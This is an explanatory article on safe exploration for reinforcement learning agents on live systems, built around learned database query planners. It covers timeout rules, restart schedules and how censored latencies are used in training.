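# Safe exploration for reinforcement learning agents on live systems: timeouts, simulation-to-reality transfer and the cost of slow learning

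## Learning by trial and error on a running system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by acting and seeing how well its actions turn out. The program is the *agent*, and the system it acts on is the *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the current situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, and the agent adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The main difference from supervised learning is that the agent is never told which action would have been correct, whereas supervised training data include the right answers, as Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's choices also determine which data it sees next, so an agent that chooses badly also gathers poor data.

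Many of the best-known agents learned in games, where the only consequence of a mistake is a lost game. Learning is harder on a *live system*, meaning a real system in operation rather than a simulator or an isolated copy. Each *trial* there (an action, or a sequence of actions, that the agent carries out to learn from the result) takes real time on real machines, sometimes in front of real users.

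### Planning a database query

Databases make a good example because the task is easy to state and a mistake is easy to measure. Someone who wants the names of all actors in Swedish films from 1994 writes a query that describes the wanted rows in the database's tables, but not how to find them. A component called the query optimizer, or planner, chooses a *query plan*, the sequence of operations by which the database answers the query. Much of the work is joining tables, which means matching the rows of one with the rows of another. A plan that joins small pieces first is usually quick, while one that joins two huge tables first and discards most of the result later can be very slow. All valid plans for a query return the same rows, but their speeds can differ by orders of magnitude.

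*Balsa* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2022) treats the query planner's job as a reinforcement learning problem, with Balsa as the agent and the database as the environment. For a query over four tables, A, B, C and D, the starting state is the four separate tables. Each action joins two tables or earlier join results by a particular method, such as a hash join, a merge join or a nested loop. The agent might join A with C, then B with D, and then join the two pairs. That completes the plan, and the database runs it. The reward is the negative of the *latency*, the time from the start of the trial to its result. The agent gets no reward for individual joins, so it has to work out from a single number which of its choices made the plan fast or slow.

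Even this small query has 405 possible plans, because its four tables can be joined pair by pair in 15 ways and each of the three joins can use any of three methods. Queries in the Join Order Benchmark, the test set for most of Yang and colleagues' experiments, average eight joins. By the same calculation, a query of that size has roughly 13 billion plans, although a planner can skip the many that join tables with no condition linking them.

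The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Balsa's policy uses estimates of *value*, the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. Its value network, a neural network, takes a query and a partial plan and predicts how long the whole query will take if the finished plan contains that partial plan. To choose a first join, the agent compares the predicted times for A with B, A with C and so on, and favours the lowest. Joining A with C might be slow in itself but still be the best first join if it leaves little work for the later ones.

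At first, these predictions are guesses. An agent that always takes the action with the best prediction (*exploitation*) can settle on the first tolerable plan it finds and never discover a better one. So it also has to try actions whose value it doesn't know (*exploration*). In the simplest textbook method, the agent picks a random action with some small probability. For a planner, that means running a random plan, and most random plans are slow.

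### The stall

In Go, chess and Atari games, a bad move usually ends the game sooner because the opponent exploits it. A beginner's worst trials are therefore its shortest, and it can quickly start again. Yang and colleagues point out that the reverse is true of query plans, where a bad plan runs longer. Because the reward is negative latency, any set of plans started at the same moment on identical machines will finish in order from best to worst.

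*Towards a Hands-Free Query Optimizer through Deep Learning* (Marcus and Papaemmanouil, 2019) had described the same difficulty three years earlier. Many learning algorithms assume, usually without stating it, that a poor performance takes no longer to score than a good one. This is true of video games, but a good query plan takes seconds to evaluate and a poor one can take hours. Marcus and Papaemmanouil had already built a planning agent, ReJOIN, which took its reward from the database's cost estimates and so never had to wait for a query to run. When they switched the reward to real latency, the first plans could not finish in any reasonable time.

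The problem arises whenever the agent should minimise the length of a trial, or something that grows with it. It is not limited to games, since a robot that falls over also ends its trial early.

Balsa learns in rounds. In each round, it plans all its training queries, has the database run the plans, and updates its value network only after the last plan finishes, so one slow plan can delay the whole update. A *stall* is a period in which learning pauses because a trial has not yet returned its reward.

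Suppose a round has 94 queries, and 93 of the plans take one second each while one takes two hours. Run one after another, the plans take 7,293 seconds, and the bad plan accounts for 98.7% of that. Running them in parallel on 94 machines only shortens the round to 7,200 seconds, and 93 machines are idle for all but the first second, a total of about 186 machine-hours. If the bad plan had also taken one second, a single machine could have completed 77 rounds in the time it spent on this one. Yang and colleagues trained Balsa for 500 rounds on this benchmark. That many rounds would take 13 hours at 94 seconds each, but 42 days if every round included one two-hour plan.

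The agent could instead learn from the 93 quick results without waiting for the slow one. But it would learn the most about which plans to avoid from the slow result, and until that arrives it may well propose similar plans again. If one more two-hour plan starts every 93 seconds, about 77 of them will be running at once by the time the first finishes.

The two-hour plan is an invented figure, but a plausible one. Yang and colleagues had six untrained agents with random value networks each plan 94 queries from the Join Order Benchmark. They compared these plans with those of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database that its developers have refined for more than 20 years. The median agent's plans took 45 times as long in total as PostgreSQL's. The slowest agent's took 79 times as long, 2.5 hours against 2 minutes. The experiment was small, and it is unclear from the totals whether a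 few terrible plans or many mediocre ones were to blame. Still, these times cover only a single round, before the agents had learned anything. The slowdown can also exceed 79-fold, since some of ReJOIN's plans were too slow to finish.

Slow plans also occur after the first round. *LIMAO* (2025) presents a framework for planners that keep learning as conditions change, and it counts any plan that runs for more than 512 seconds as bad. In its experiments, the original Balsa hit that limit during training significantly more often than a version rebuilt on the framework.

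### Four costs of a bad trial

Yang and colleagues ran their queries on dedicated machines, one query at a time on each, over data that did not change, so their experiment measures little besides time. On a live system, a bad trial can do four kinds of harm, and no single remedy addresses all four.

| Cost | Example | Main remedies | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The agent waits two hours for one latency | A timeout (a time limit after which the system stops the trial); prior learning in a simulator | The true latency stays unknown; the simulator can be wrong |
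| Occupied resources | The query holds memory, a connection and locks while other requests queue | A timeout; a cap on how many trials run at once | A backlog can outlast the trial that caused it |
| Harm to users | A customer's page does not load | Restrictions on what the agent may try; a fallback policy, a simple safe controller that takes over near an unsafe state | Somebody has to know beforehand what is dangerous |
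| Lasting damage | Lost records, a broken machine | Trials on a copy of the system, or in a simulator | The copy may not behave like the original |

Longer trials often use more resources, but not always. A plan can fill the server's memory in three seconds, while a two-hour query run at night on a spare machine delays only the agent. Even a trial that uses few resources can disrupt others if it holds locks (claims that a running operation holds on data so that others cannot change it), because everyone who needs the same data has to wait.

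Harm to users depends on who is exposed to the trial and may have nothing to do with how long it lasts. Companies that build self-driving cars advertise that they fine-tune their software on data from cars already on the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents involving such vehicles. In both, the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding of probable cause centred on the lack of adequate safety measures more than on the technical failures. One company had written safety protocols but largely neglected them. Restricting the agent or having a human ready to take over therefore protects users only as long as people keep doing it.

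A timeout is nearly useless against lasting damage. It can stop a trial that is still running, but it cannot restore a record that the agent deleted in the first second. Query planning is a low-risk example and in this respect a misleading one, because a query that only reads data returns the same rows and leaves the tables unchanged whichever plan the agent picks. Stopping the query is nearly always enough there, but a timeout can't be expected to work as well for an agent that sends messages, changes settings or moves a heavy arm.

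### What "safe exploration" means

*Safe exploration* is trying new actions while keeping the harm, cost or delay of the trials within a stated limit. Amodei and colleagues (2016) gave an early and influential statement of the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argued that exploring is dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well. An agent playing an Atari game will lose some points at worst, they observed, but a robot helicopter can hit the ground, and other agents can end up in states they cannot leave. Their remedies included exploring in simulation, staying within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, and asking a human before a risky step.

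The definition leaves open what the limit applies to, and researchers have made different choices. A system that is safe under one choice can fail badly under another.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says the prevalent approach in recent years is to aim for **few or no constraint violations**. The designer defines a cost separately from the reward and sets a budget *d*. For the query planner, the reward might be speed and the cost might be memory. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) requires the policy's expected cost to stay at or below *d* in every episode of learning. Poor performance during learning is acceptable and only adds to the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start.

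A penalty in the reward does not have the same effect. Bista gives the example of an agent that loses 100 points for a collision but may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere. Similarly, a planner that loses points for using memory could keep using more until the server ran out, as long as it gained more points for speed. Separating cost from reward prevents that trade-off, but the budget usually limits an *expected* cost, so the average can be acceptable even if one plan in a thousand takes the server down.

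Papers also differ in how strictly they count violations. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up violations over all of learning. Its guarantee allows a bounded amount in each episode of an initial estimation phase and none after that. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a stricter guarantee: every policy the agent executes, including exploratory ones, stays within its constraints with probability at least 1 − *Tδ*, where *T* is the number of rounds and *δ* is a failure probability the designer chooses. The permitted chance of failure grows with the number of rounds. If *δ* is one in a million, there is up to a 1% chance that some policy breaks a constraint during ten thousand rounds.

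Yang and colleagues use "safe" to mean that trial time is bounded. Their *safe execution* uses timeouts to keep any round from stalling, and their *safe exploration* chooses untried plans from among those the value network already ranks highly, which they describe as only "probably good". An unsafe plan here is a slow one, and harm is not considered. This usage is reasonable for a database on dedicated machines, but a reader from robotics could easily take it for a much stronger guarantee.

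Most live systems already have a working controller, and their operators would like the learning agent not to do worse while it learns. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a condition on total reward. At every moment, the agent must have earned at least (1 − *α*) times what the existing policy would have earned, where *α* is the fraction of reward the operator will accept losing. No agent can guarantee this for actual rewards, because even a perfect policy can fall behind through bad luck. The paper therefore compares expected rewards, given the policies the agent has actually run, and requires the condition to hold with high probability.

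A condition on the total lets the agent save up spare time for exploration. Suppose a round takes 2 minutes with PostgreSQL's plans and the operator tolerates 10% more. Each round that uses those plans then leaves 12 seconds to spare. A single round as slow as the slowest random agent's, at 2.5 hours, would require 739 such rounds beforehand, or about a day of running the old planner. On many systems this calculation is too optimistic. Garcelon and colleagues note that an exploratory action can leave the agent in a bad state where the old policy would also do poorly, so returning to that policy may not rebuild the spare time. A planner on an unchanging database avoids this problem because each query starts afresh.

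This kind of safety restricts how the agent learns without changing its final goal. But a constraint on cost can change which policy is best, as *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out. For operators who cannot accept even one terrible episode, *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay close to the old policy's in every episode, instead of letting the agent offset bad episodes with reward saved up from good ones.

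Even after training, whether Balsa beats PostgreSQL can depend on whether queries are compared in total or one by one. Yang and colleagues found that Balsa's plans ran a set of unseen test queries 1.7 times as fast overall as PostgreSQL's, with the slowdowns mostly in queries that were quick anyway. *RELOAD* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two query by query on 26 queries from the same benchmark, and Balsa failed to beat PostgreSQL on 15. Both results can hold because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses in the total, but a user who runs only those 15 queries gains nothing by switching to Balsa.

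## How long to let a trial run

A timeout is the simplest remedy for a stall because it requires only a time limit, with no model of the database or prior knowledge of which plans are bad. If the limit is too long, the agent still spends most of its time waiting. If it is too short, the database keeps stopping plans that were about to finish, and the agent gets no latency measurement from the time spent running them.

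The trade-off is easiest to calculate for an agent that draws plans at random, each independently of the last, until one finishes. Let *L* be the latency of a random plan and *t* the limit. An attempt takes *L* seconds if the plan finishes in time and *t* seconds if it doesn't, so its average length is E[min(*L*, *t*)], the expected value of the smaller of the two. The attempt succeeds with probability P(*L* ≤ *t*). If that probability is one in five, the agent needs five attempts on average, and in general it needs 1 / P(*L* ≤ *t*). The expected time per finished trial is therefore:

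E[min(*L*, *t*)] / P(*L* ≤ *t*)

Suppose 20% of plans take 1 second, 50% take 10 seconds and 30% take 1,000 seconds.

| Limit | Average time per attempt | Chance of finishing | Expected time per finished trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 s | 20% | 5.0 s |
| 9 s | 7.4 s | 20% | 37.0 s |
| 10 s | 8.2 s | 70% | 11.7 s |
| 999 s | 304.9 s | 70% | 435.6 s |
| None | 305.2 s | 100% | 305.2 s |

The 1-second limit cuts off four out of five plans but is still 61 times as fast as having no limit. Raising the limit can reduce or increase this speed. With a 9-second limit, the agent spends 9 seconds on every 10-second plan and stops it just before it finishes. A 999-second limit is worse than no limit for the same reason. A good limit is just above a cluster of latencies, and the best cluster depends on the proportion of plans in each. If only 2% of plans took 1 second and 68% took 10, the 1-second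 limit would require 50 seconds per finished trial and the 10-second limit only 14.

### Choosing a limit without knowing the latencies

When an agent starts on a new system, these proportions are unknown. Computer scientists have studied the same difficulty in Las Vegas algorithms, which always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable time. Restarting one with fresh random choices is often quicker than waiting for it to finish. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives the expected time of the best possible restart strategy, up to a constant factor, as the smallest value of *Q*(*q*)/*q*, where *Q*(*q*) is the time within which a fraction *q* of runs finish. In the example above, the candidates are 1/0.2 = 5 seconds, 10/0.7 = 14.3 seconds and 1,000/1 = 1,000 seconds.

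Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that a fixed schedule of limits comes close to this optimum for any distribution. The limits, in whatever unit of time the user picks, are:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every second run of a given length, the schedule adds one run of twice that length. The first 15 runs spend 8 units of time at each of the 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-unit limits. The expected total time exceeds that of the best fixed limit by at most a logarithmic factor. In the example, with a unit of one second, the schedule takes about 7 seconds per finished trial, compared with 5 for an agent that knew the distribution and chose the 1-second limit. A randomised version also works. Before each run, the agent picks a whole number *t* with probability proportional to 1/*t*² and stops the run after *t* seconds.

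*SkinnerDB* (Trummer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to query planning. Unlike Balsa, which learns from one query to the next, SkinnerDB learns the best join order while running a single query. It divides each table into batches. In each trial, it picks a join order and uses it to join one batch of the first table with the remaining data in the others. The join order earns a reward of one if the batch finishes and zero otherwise. The learning algorithm favours join orders that have done well or that it has rarely tried.

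Even one batch can take a very long time under a bad join order, so each trial needs a limit. The ideal limit is the time the best join order would need, which nobody knows in advance. An ordinary database discards its intermediate results when it stops a query, so if the limit is slightly too short, every trial fails and the query never advances.

Trummer and colleagues use a *pyramid scheme* whose time limits are powers of two. For each new trial, SkinnerDB picks the longest limit whose total time, including the new trial, would not exceed the time already spent at any shorter limit. Working through this rule by hand gives the same first 15 limits as the schedule of Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman. They prove that the total times spent at any two limits in use never differ by more than a factor of two. The right limit therefore gets a reasonable share of the time, whichever it is, and is at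 most twice as long as the best join order needs. SkinnerDB also keeps a separate record of join orders for each limit, because a join order that fails at 1 second might be the best choice at 8 seconds, and a shared record would count the early failures against it.

This protection can add a lot of running time. When Trummer and colleagues ran the scheme on top of PostgreSQL, the Join Order Benchmark took 13,348 seconds, compared with 726 for PostgreSQL alone. They also built a hybrid that spends half its time on the database's own plan, doubling the time limit each time the plan fails to finish. The hybrid takes at most about five times as long as the ordinary plan, and on PostgreSQL it took 2,658 seconds, or 3.7 times as long. On MonetDB, another database, it cut the total from 986 seconds to 762, because MonetDB had chosen very poor join orders for a few queries. The slowdown on PostgreSQL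 also comes partly from its more frequent disk reads, which make switching join orders slower.

Trummer and colleagues also wrote their own execution engine, which saves its position whenever it stops, so it doesn't need the pyramid. It uses one short limit throughout, switches join orders thousands of times a second, and finished the benchmark in 183 seconds. This engine differs from PostgreSQL in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of saving progress. But it makes sense that the choice of limit matters much less when stopping a trial wastes almost no time. Most databases can't pause and resume a query like this, and the other planners in this section lose all the work done on a plan when they stop it.

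### Balsa's single limit

The restart schedule suits an agent that starts with no information and needs only a plan that finishes. Balsa differs because after one round it has a plan for each training query and a record of how long that plan took.

In the first round, Balsa lets every plan run to the end. This is reasonable only because the agent has already trained in a simulator and should avoid the worst plans. From the second round on, the database stops any plan that has run for 2*T*, where *T* is the time the slowest query took in the first round. If the slowest query in a later round takes a shorter time, *T*′, the limit for the next round falls to 2*T*′. A stopped plan gets a large made-up latency, which discourages the agent from proposing similar plans.

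The rule ensures that every training query has a known plan that finishes within the limit. The factor of two allows for the same plan taking longer on some runs than on others. Yang and colleagues describe the falling limit as an implicit curriculum, in which the task becomes harder as the agent improves.

However, a single limit covers all the queries, and it is based on the slowest one. (The paper's introduction describes a separate limit for each query, but its detailed account of the algorithm has only one.) If the slowest query takes 30 seconds, the limit is 60, so a query that normally takes 0.2 seconds can run for 300 times as long before the database stops it. If all 94 training queries got bad plans in the same round and ran one after another, the round could take 94 minutes. This limit is far better than none, but it is loose for a set of queries that PostgreSQL finishes in about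 two minutes.

The limit can also get stuck. If one query takes 30 seconds under every plan, the limit stays at 60 seconds for the other 93, however fast they become. Read literally, the rule also leaves the limit unchanged after any round in which the database stops a plan, because that plan has already run for longer than *T*.

The factor of two does not seem to be special. In *Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization*, Tao, Maus and colleagues (2025) compared their own system with Balsa and found that a factor of 1.5 improved Balsa's results throughout their experiments.

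Yang and colleagues trained agents with and without timeouts on the Join Order Benchmark, keeping everything else the same. Agents with timeouts matched PostgreSQL about 35% sooner. Balsa normally takes about 1.4 hours to do so, which means agents without timeouts would have needed roughly two. Timeouts also eliminated unpredictable spikes in the total time of the training queries. These spikes occurred whenever an agent without timeouts tried a very slow plan, sometimes after it had already caught up with PostgreSQL.

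The timeouts saved time and made training steadier, but both groups ended up with similar performance on the training queries. The agents with timeouts also ran more plans in the same number of hours, and Yang and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that seeing a wider variety of plans helps an agent with new queries.

All the agents in this experiment had trained in the simulator and used Balsa's cautious exploration. These precautions removed most of the terrible plans before any timeout could act. An agent without them would probably save far more than 35% with a timeout. However, Balsa's rule would give it a poor limit at the start, because the first round has no limit and one two-hour plan in that round would set the next limit at four hours.

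Careless exploration wastes time even with timeouts. In early experiments, Yang and colleagues had the agent occasionally pick a random plan. These plans often ran until they timed out, which slowed learning.

### Setting a limit for each plan

A planner that records each query's best time so far can use it as the time limit for that query's new plans. A new plan that runs longer than this can't be the fastest.

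Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule at Microsoft Research in *Query Performance Tuning with Optimal Exploration of Optimizer Cost Model Parameter Space*. Their system varies the numbers that an ordinary planner uses to estimate costs, such as the assumed cost of reading a random page from disk, and collects all the different plans that result. A query can have from one to several hundred of these candidates, and the system runs them to find the fastest. With a *progressive timeout*, the time limit starts at the default plan's running time and drops whenever a candidate beats it.

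The total time depends on the order in which the candidates run. In a search over 100 candidates, one might take 10 seconds while the others and the default plan take 100 seconds each. If the fast candidate runs first, every other candidate stops after 10 seconds and the search takes 1,000 seconds. If it runs last, the search takes 9,910 seconds.

Wu and colleagues compared this with a *round-robin timeout*, which is less sensitive to order. It gives every candidate 1 second, then restarts them all with 2 seconds, then 4, and so on until one finishes. In the example, the first four rounds take 1,500 seconds and the fast candidate finishes in the fifth. The total is between 2,500 and about 3,100 seconds, whatever the order. The paper's analysis implies that this method has the better worst case when the ratio of the slowest candidate's time to the fastest's exceeds a threshold somewhere between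 two and four. If the candidates all take similar times, the early rounds are wasted.

In the experiments, the round-robin version took between 1.8 and 2.4 times as long as the progressive timeout on all six workloads, for example 76.7 hours against 34.5 on the Join Order Benchmark. This is probably because the candidates all came from a competent planner and the default plan already provided a tolerable limit. Doubling schedules are useful when nothing is known in advance about how long a trial should run, and a system with a working planner has less need of them.

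A prediction can make the limit tighter still. Yi, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization*, present LimeQO, which tunes thousands of recurring queries at once while the database is idle or on a snapshot of it. For each query, it chooses among 49 settings that turn particular join and scan methods on or off. LimeQO arranges the known latencies in a table with one row per query and one column per setting, and fills in the gaps with predictions based on how similar queries responded. The limit for a new trial is the smaller of two numbers:

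min(best latency known for this query, *α* × predicted latency of this plan)

The first number stops a plan once it has run as long as the best known plan. The second stops a plan once it has run for *α* times its predicted time, even if it might still beat the best known plan. Suppose a query's best known plan takes 60 seconds, LimeQO predicts 5 seconds for an untried one, and *α* is 2. The database stops the new plan after 10 seconds. If it would have finished in 12, LimeQO has for the moment missed a plan five times as fast as the old one, but it can quickly move on to another query where the prediction may be better.

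This kind of rule matters because there are so many possible trials. On a benchmark of 3,133 queries, running every query with every setting would take 12 days. After 1.5 hours of exploration, LimeQO had cut the time to run all the queries once from 2.94 hours to 1.45. This result reflects the whole system, including its choice of which plans to try, so it does not show how much the time limit contributed.

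These rules can set very different limits for the same trial. For example, a query's best plan so far might take 2 seconds, the slowest query in the workload 60 seconds, and an untried plan might have a predicted latency of 0.5 seconds. Balsa's rule would allow the untried plan 120 seconds, the progressive timeout would allow it 2 seconds, and LimeQO's rule, again with *α* at 2, would allow it 1 second.

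### When a limit is too tight

Stopping a plan as soon as it falls behind the best one makes sense if the only goal is to find out whether that plan is the fastest. But a learning agent also uses each trial to judge similar plans, and a very short trial provides little information about them.

Tao and colleagues found evidence of this with BayesQO, a system that spends hours looking for the best plan for a single query. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the minimum of a function that is slow to measure. BayesQO places plans in a space where similar plans should lie close together, then fits a statistical model that predicts the latency at each point and gives a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It then picks a promising plan, runs it, and updates the model.

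In one experiment, Tao and colleagues searched for a better plan for one query from the Join Order Benchmark under several timeout rules. Using the best time so far as the limit produced the worst final plan. They attribute this to short limits hiding how slow the stopped plans were. If the best plan takes 1 second and the database stops every other plan at that point, a plan that needed 1.2 seconds and a plan that needed two hours produce the same record. There may well be a faster plan near the 1.2-second one and there probably isn't one near the two-hour one, but the model steers the search away from both because their records are identical.

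BayesQO's own rule sets a different limit for each trial. Before running a plan, it works out how the model would change if the database stopped the plan after *τ* seconds. It then chooses the shortest *τ* that satisfies:

*y*\* ≤ *μ*′(*τ*) − *κσ*′(*τ*)

Here *y*\* is the best latency so far, *μ*′(*τ*) is the model's prediction for the new plan after such a timeout, and *σ*′(*τ*) is the standard deviation of that prediction. The constant *κ* sets the width of the safety margin.

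Suppose the best plan takes 1 second and *κ* is 2. If a 1-second timeout would leave the model predicting 1.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3, the right-hand side is 1.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the timeout is too short. If a 1.5-second timeout would give a prediction of 1.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.35, the right-hand side is 1.2, so the timeout is long enough and a slightly shorter one might do. Since a plan should always look worse the longer it runs before timing out, BayesQO can find the shortest adequate timeout by repeatedly halving the range.

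A plan that runs past 1 second is already slower than the best one, but letting it continue gives information about neighbouring plans. Plans in poorly explored regions therefore get longer trials than plans in regions the model already predicts to be bad.

In the single-query test, this rule led to faster plans than the alternatives and used less database time. In another of Tao and colleagues' examples, for the first hour BayesQO let plans run slightly longer than the best one it had found. After about an hour and a half it found a much faster plan, and most time limits then dropped to near the new best time.

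A test on one query is weak evidence for a general rule, and Tao and colleagues present their explanation of why the tightest limit failed only as a possibility. Such a limit also seems to work in some systems. One of their comparison methods runs random plans and learns nothing from them except the best time so far. They used that time as its limit, since a longer run could not have helped it. LimeQO never exceeds the best known time either, even though it does learn from its timeouts. This may work because LimeQO has only 49 options per query and can draw on thousands of other queries, whereas BayesQO has to learn about an enormous space of plans from trials of a single query. That explanation is a guess, since no experiment here compares the two systems under each other's rules.

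Wu and colleagues found that stopping a plan early has another drawback, because the database reports how long each step took only when the plan finishes. Those timings are useful because many candidate plans share the same slow step, such as reading a large table through an unsuitable index. When a plan finishes, their system notes up to two *bottleneck* steps, each taking at least 20% of the plan's time, and skips all remaining candidates that contain the same ones. Combined with the progressive timeout, this method found plans as good as those from running every candidate to the end, in much less time.

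The two techniques conflict, though. Most databases give no timings for individual steps when they stop a plan early, so a stopped plan can't rule out any others. On one benchmark, STATS, which has 146 queries, the search was faster when Wu and colleagues removed the timeout and kept only the skipping. Some plans ran longer, but each one that finished eliminated more of the remaining plans.

They also tried skipping plans with an overall structure similar to one already run, without looking at the timings. This shortened the search further but sometimes discarded good plans. On STATS, the resulting plans were closer in speed to the untuned defaults than to the best available. Two plans can look almost alike and still differ greatly in latency, and only a long enough trial will reveal the difference.

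On a live system, a user is waiting for the answer, which limits how long a trial can run. Yang, Tao, Yi and Wu all measured their systems with no user waiting. If a trial reaches its time limit *t*, the database has to stop it and start again with the old plan. If the old plan takes *b* seconds and the database can stop the trial cleanly, the user waits up to *t* + *b* seconds. Setting *t* equal to *b* at most doubles the wait. Under Balsa's rule, the user with the 2-second query from the earlier example could wait 122 seconds.

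The best time limit for users is therefore often shorter than the best one for the learner. BayesQO and LimeQO avoid this conflict by exploring offline. They try new plans when the database is idle or on a read-only snapshot, where a long trial uses only machine time, and store the fastest plan they find for each query. A user's query gets a new plan only after that plan has run to completion and was faster than the default.

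## What a cut-off trial tells the learner

When the database stops a plan after 10 seconds, the agent learns that the plan needed more than 10 seconds, but not how much more. Statisticians call this a *censored observation*, a measurement known only to exceed some value. A study of hard-drive lifetimes also produces censored observations if it ends while some drives are still running.

A value network like Balsa's trains on plans paired with latencies, so the agent has to assign a latency to the stopped plan or change the way it trains. Recording a 10-second timeout as the latency always understates it, and Yi and colleagues warn that the model will then treat the plan as one that finished in 10 seconds. Suppose the network gives ten similar plans the same prediction because it can't tell them apart. Nine took 8 seconds, and the database stopped the tenth at 10. Training usually minimises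 the squared error, so the best single prediction is the average, 8.2 seconds. If the tenth plan would have run for two hours, the true average is 727 seconds, but the agent will go on proposing plans like these because their predicted latency is so low.

Yang and colleagues preferred to risk overestimating, so Balsa records every stopped plan as 4,096 seconds, whatever the limit was. The same ten plans then average 417 seconds, which rightly marks the group as slow if the tenth needed two hours. But if it needed 11 seconds, the true average is 8.3 seconds, and the penalty makes a decent group of plans look 50 times as slow as it is.

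The penalty harms plans that resemble the stopped one, but Balsa reduces this harm by training the network towards the best latency recorded for any of the query's plans that contain the same partial plan. Suppose a plan starts by joining A with C, continues badly and times out. If an earlier plan also began with A and C and finished in 2 seconds, that first join keeps its 2-second label. Only partial plans that have never appeared in a finished plan get the penalty label of 4,096.

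The agent could also discard the stopped trial. That biases the sample toward fast plans, because only those finish, and leaves the network with few examples of what to avoid.

### Scoring a prediction against a lower bound

The alternative is to record exactly what the agent knows, "more than 10 seconds", and to change the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. The standard way to do this is the Tobit likelihood, which goes back to a 1958 paper by the economist James Tobin. For each plan, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A trial then contributes one of two terms to the log-likelihood:

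finished after *y* seconds: log *φ*((*y* − *μ*)/*σ*) − log *σ*

stopped after *c* seconds: log [1 − *Φ*((*c* − *μ*)/*σ*)]

*φ* is the density of the standard normal distribution, and *Φ*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The first term is largest when the prediction matches the measured latency. The second is the logarithm of the probability, under the model, that the plan runs past *c*. The loss is the negative of the sum over all trials.

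Suppose a plan is stopped at 10 seconds and *σ* is 2. If the model predicted a mean of 12, the limit is one standard deviation below the mean, so the model gave the plan an 84% chance of running past 10 seconds, and the loss is −log 0.84 = 0.17. If it predicted 6, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean, the chance was 2.3%, and the loss is 3.8. A prediction of 100 gives a loss of almost zero. Predictions of 8 and 12 would be equally wrong for a plan that finished at 10 seconds, but for a stopped plan the loss is 1.84 for 8 and 0.17 for 12.

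LimeQO uses a simpler method that needs no standard deviation. In LimeQO+, the version with a neural network, a stopped trial adds to the loss only if the predicted latency is below the limit, and the amount added is the square of the shortfall. The version without a neural network applies the same idea to its table of latencies. If its estimate for a stopped plan is below the limit, LimeQO raises it to the limit, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

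The table shows the loss for four predictions about a plan that the database stopped at 10 seconds. The rows use different scales, so only the change in loss along each row is meaningful.

| How the agent treats the stopped plan | Predicts 6 s | Predicts 10 s | Predicts 12 s | Predicts 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records 10 s, squared error | 16 | 0 | 4 | 8,100 |
| Records 4,096 s, squared error | 16.7 million | 16.7 million | 16.7 million | 16.0 million |
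| Tobit, *σ* = 2 | 3.8 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0 |
| LimeQO+ | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recording 10 seconds penalises a prediction of 12 seconds, which could well be right. With Balsa's penalty, predictions of 6 and 12 are almost equally bad, and training pushes both towards 4,096. The other two methods push a prediction up only until it is consistent with what happened. Beyond that point they have almost no effect, so the prediction depends on what the model learned from similar plans that finished.

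Yi and colleagues measured the effect of censoring on their benchmark of 3,133 queries. With censoring, LimeQO+ needed half an hour of exploration to cut the total from about three hours to 1.5. Without it, LimeQO+ needed 0.9 hours. Both versions stopped slow plans early, so the difference comes from what they learned from the stopped plans. The version without censoring left those plans out of its training, so the experiment is evidence against discarding them, but it did not test Balsa's penalty. The exploration times count only the hours in which the database ran trial plans, and leave out the considerable computing time that the neural network needs. Censoring helped the version without a neural network less, making its results steadier, and better after about two hours of exploration.

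In an earlier comparison of more alternatives, *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020), Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the running time of programs under different settings. They compared the Tobit loss with recording the limit as the true value, with dropping the stopped runs, and with a method published in 1979 by Schmee and Hahn. Their method replaces each stopped run's time with the average time the model predicts for runs that exceed the limit. In the example above, a model that predicted 12 seconds would fill in 12.6, and one that predicted 6 would fill in 10.7. The model then trains on these numbers, makes new predictions, and replaces the stopped runs' times again.

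On artificial test functions, recording the limit was usually the worst choice by a wide margin. The Tobit loss did best overall, but its advantage depended on how much data was missing. On one function with light censoring, its typical error was 8.2, compared with 14.0 for Schmee and Hahn's method, 15.1 for dropping the stopped runs and 24.6 for recording the limit. With heavy censoring, the first three methods had errors of 21 to 23, and recording the limit had an error of 57. Dropping the stopped runs can evidently work if enough of the others finish in the right places, but it did worse on real running times from a program that solves logic problems. As the networks received more of this data, the error didn't change much for those trained with the Tobit loss, but it rose strongly for the other methods. Networks that dropped the stopped runs or recorded the limit tended to predict something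 close to the average for every setting, which is useless for choosing between settings.

The Tobit loss also has a weakness. A network's predictions can become arbitrarily high in a region where every trial timed out. Eggensperger and colleagues point out that several networks trained on the same data can then disagree wildly about the region, even though they all predict poor results there. An agent that explores wherever its networks disagree would keep returning to that region. The researchers avoided this by training a single new network in each round and trying the setting it predicted to be best.

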